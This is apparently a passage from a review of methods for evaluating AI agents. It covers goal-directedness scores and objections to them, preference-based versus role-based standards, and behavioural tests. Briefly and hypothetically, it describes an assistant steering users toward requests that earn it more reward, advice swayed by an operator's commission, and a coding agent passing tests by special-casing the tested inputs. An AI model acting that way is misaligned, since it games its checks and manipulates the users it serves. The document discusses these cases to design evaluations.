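Long conversations can make models less accurate, which might have explained the shortfall. The researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in one equally long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did not.

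A model's measured skill also depends on its effort, which weakens the method. Suppose the model in the example could have averaged 17 cm but was just as careless in the separate measuring task as in the main one. The simulations would then predict 16.5 cm, and the model would score 1 despite its carelessness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, and their method avoids this problem only if that is true. They also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which happened mostly with smaller models. If some of these runs failed because the model stopped working towards the goal, leaving them out raised its score.

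A shortfall can also reflect a preference that competes with the stated goal. For example, developers may have trained a model to finish quickly. If another measurement would add 0.05 cm to the average tower, but the model treats the delay as equivalent to losing 0.1 cm, stopping satisfies its preferences better. This counts as weak goal-directedness under GD, and telling the model that it can measure without limit doesn't remove the preference. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. All eight models are now out of date, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current agents.

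### Objections to these scores

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They begin with cases in which a mouse's actions make no difference to the outcome. There may be no cheese, or the mouse may end up in the same black hole whichever way it goes. In such cases, searching for cheese looks no different from wandering about.

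MEG is zero in both cases. This is reasonable if MEG measures evidence of a goal, because the mouse's moves provide none, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for capability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory help with such cases. But if an agent can't affect the result, the best it can do is the same as acting at random, and Everitt and colleagues' formula divides zero by zero.

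A harder problem is how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a wide margin may play in the same way. An evaluator can distinguish some of these goals by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with another food, but can always add another detail to the description. This is a serious objection to claims about what an agent really wants, but it matters less when the evaluator has stated the goal. A company that wants its agent to keep a server running can measure how well that goal predicts the agent's actions, even if a more specific goal would predict them equally well.

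Other agents make the calculation much harder. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one moves away from it. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed probabilities, so it cannot represent a rival that adapts to the agent's strategy. Methods from game theory can, but they require assumptions about what each mouse knows and whether the two cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

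Looking inside an agent may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The evidence is limited because, as they concede, the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. In the research on personas, probes that used a model's internal activity instead of its weights predicted which tasks the model would choose.

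Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits an agent, not a property of the agent alone. A follower of Dennett could accept this, since Dennett justifies attributing a goal by its usefulness for prediction. An evaluator should still report the goal, variables and situations used to produce a score, because changing any of them can change the score.

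### Why preferences may be the wrong standard

An agent can use all its skill to pursue a goal and still behave badly. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness; for example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. One response is to judge the agent by how well it satisfies people's preferences instead of how well it achieves a single goal.

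*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects four assumptions as general principles: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. The paper accepts a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality.

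Their main objection is that preferences come from values and reasons, and may serve those values badly. People's preferences change as they learn and reflect, and can also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. An assistant that only satisfies preferences has no basis for choosing between a person's current preferences and the ones they will have next year. It could also succeed by making the person's preferences easier to satisfy.

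Letting the standard vary with the request doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an assistant maximises its total points, earning 9 for a good translation and 5 for good tax advice. It then has a reason to steer the user towards asking for translations, even if the user needs help with tax. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on a proposal by Thornley, suggest an agent that ranks results within any given series of requests but has no preference between one series and another. Such an agent would have no reliable tendency to steer the user. Nobody yet knows how to build one at scale. An evaluator who treated every missing preference as a defect would mark such an agent down for a feature that makes it safer.

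Developers often use people's preferences as evidence of a standard rather than as the standard itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters chose. Raters usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making this explicit by judging each AI system against standards suited to its role.

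Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that such standards should include the reasons behind them. Two people may put their career before their relationships, one out of ambition and the other under pressure from family. Their identical rankings don't show that only the first is doing what they value. Written principles can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that unstructured text leaves a model to infer how the principles fit together. For example, a moderation system following a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one.

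Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. These are structured descriptions that distinguish values from cravings and passing fashions, represent shared norms as well as individual wants, and contain enough justification to guide decisions in new situations. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations, but they identify a problem that also affects questionnaires for AI agents. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about the right conflicts, such as keeping a promise under pressure, and must already have an idea of what integrity is to choose those questions.

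### Turning a role into requirements

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several marks of a good assistant, and an evaluator can turn these into requirements for a particular job. Suppose an AI assistant helps users choose between two job offers and writes to employers for them. One possible set of tests is:

| A good assistant | Test situation | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't presume to know what the user wants | The user hasn't said what matters to them | Asks before recommending a job |
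| Recognises that some choices are hard | The user can't weigh higher pay against living near a sick parent | Explains what each job would involve without calling either better overall |
| Respects the user's values | One employer will pay the assistant's operator a commission | Gives the same advice as it does without the commission |
| Respects other people | The user wants to invent a rival offer to get a higher salary | Refuses to invent one, but offers to help negotiate honestly |

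Each requirement describes something the evaluator can observe. To test the effect of the commission, the evaluator could run the assistant 100 times with it and 100 times without it, using the same user and jobs. If the assistant recommended the paying employer in 70 runs with the commission and 50 without it, the difference would be too large to dismiss as chance, and the assistant would fail.

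Reporting the results for each requirement separately is better than averaging them. Suppose an assistant met three of the requirements in 95% of runs, but met the fourth, not helping users lie to employers, in only 40%. Its average would be 81%, which could hide that it helped users lie in most runs.

Knowing the reason for a requirement helps in situations the requirement doesn't cover. Suppose the assistant learns that users tend to accept whichever job it lists first. The rule about commissions doesn't mention list order. But if the rule exists so that users choose by their own values, the assistant shouldn't use the order to steer them either, and the evaluator can add a test for this.

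The people who write the requirements may have conflicting interests. The assistant's operator might be happy for commissions to influence its advice, but its users would not be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on the standards, which here would include users, employers and the operator. A majority vote may not be enough, because most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, yet the copyright holders could have a fair claim to a veto. When judging what counts as harmful, it may be better to give more weight to the people most likely to be harmed. If the groups can't agree, the evaluator can score the agent against each version of the requirements and publish all the results.

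These tests can be used whether or not the agent has a complete or stable ranking of outcomes, but only if people can agree on how the role should be performed and describe that in terms of observable behaviour. Passing them doesn't reveal the agent's motives, or what it would do in situations that neither the requirements nor the reasons behind them cover.

### Testing how an agent gets its results

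Two agents can produce the same result in different ways. One negotiator might win a discount by finding common ground, and another by making threats. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should therefore study agents as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by changing the environment and recording how the agents' actions change.

Let M(A) and M(B) be the success scores of agents A and B, and let φ be a property that the evaluator cares about, such as the agent's strategy. If M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), the evaluator can't determine φ from the success score alone. A behavioural test adds a measurement of the agent's actions that differs whenever φ differs.

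This definition is too easy to satisfy. A complete recording of everything an agent does would meet it, because the recording would differ whenever the agent's strategy did. But the recording would also differ if the strategy stayed the same and only the wording of a message changed. A useful test also has to give similar results for agents with the same property.

One of their examples is a pair of customer-service agents whose customers all report being satisfied. One agent asks questions and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a refund. Cherep and colleagues suggest varying how difficult the complaint is and recording the length of the conversation. The table shows how two such agents might respond:

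| Complaint | Agent that investigates | Agent that always refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel is a day late | 2 messages, gives a new delivery date | 1 message, full refund |
| Customer paid twice | 5 messages, returns the extra payment | 1 message, full refund |
| Customer has already had a refund | 4 messages, explains that nothing more is due | 1 message, second refund |

The second agent's behaviour never changes, which suggests it is following a script. Length alone could mislead, though, because an agent could ask more questions about difficult complaints and ignore the answers. The evaluator should also note which questions the agent asks and which records it checks. The evaluator can then change one of the customer's answers to see whether the agent uses what it learns.

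For a coding agent, the evaluator could examine the edits as well as the test results, since an agent can pass by writing special cases for the tested inputs. For a shopping agent, the evaluator could change the products' ratings and see whether the agent still recommends what suits the user. Cherep and colleagues have built software that alters web pages before an agent receives them. They used it to vary prices, ratings, user profiles and "nudges" (small changes in how a page presents its options), and report that leading agents were far more sensitive than people to all of them.

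The same approach can test whether a preference is stable. Cherep and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's attitude to risk in shopping and investment decisions that have the same underlying structure. The evaluator doesn't need to assume that the agent has one attitude to risk, and a difference between the two settings would itself be a finding.

They also want developers to turn the results of these tests into training signals or constraints, then test the agent again on new cases. New cases are needed because an agent could learn to ask customer-service questions in the situations it has practised and still refund everyone in other situations.

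Behavioural tests can find only the differences the evaluator thought to look for. If two agents act identically in every situation but for different reasons, no behavioural test will tell them apart. A simulated customer or website may also differ from the real one in ways that affect the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard favour simulations too, but warn that a simulation's value depends on how closely it matches real use, which keeps changing as people find new jobs for agents.
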